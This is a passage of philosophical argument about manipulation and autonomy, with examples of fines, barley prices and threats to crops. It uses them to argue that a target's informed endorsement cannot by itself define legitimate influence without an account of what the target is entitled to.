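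This is the best of the positive tests, but it isn't independent of the negative ones. The encyclopedia points out that an account of autonomy is incomplete if it merely stipulates that some influences interfere with reasoning and others do not. To apply the second requirement, we need to know what counts as interference, and the bypassing account of manipulation left that question open.

The test is also too strict to define legitimate influence. S would not endorse the regulator's fine, and T would not endorse the cheap barley that made it leave plot A, but neither seems illegitimate. The threat to burn T's crops, which T would also not endorse, is different because T has a right to its crops. T has no right to a high price for barley, and S has no right to profit from lies. A target's informed endorsement can show that an influence was acceptable, but when the target objects, we still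 have to decide whether it was entitled to something better.
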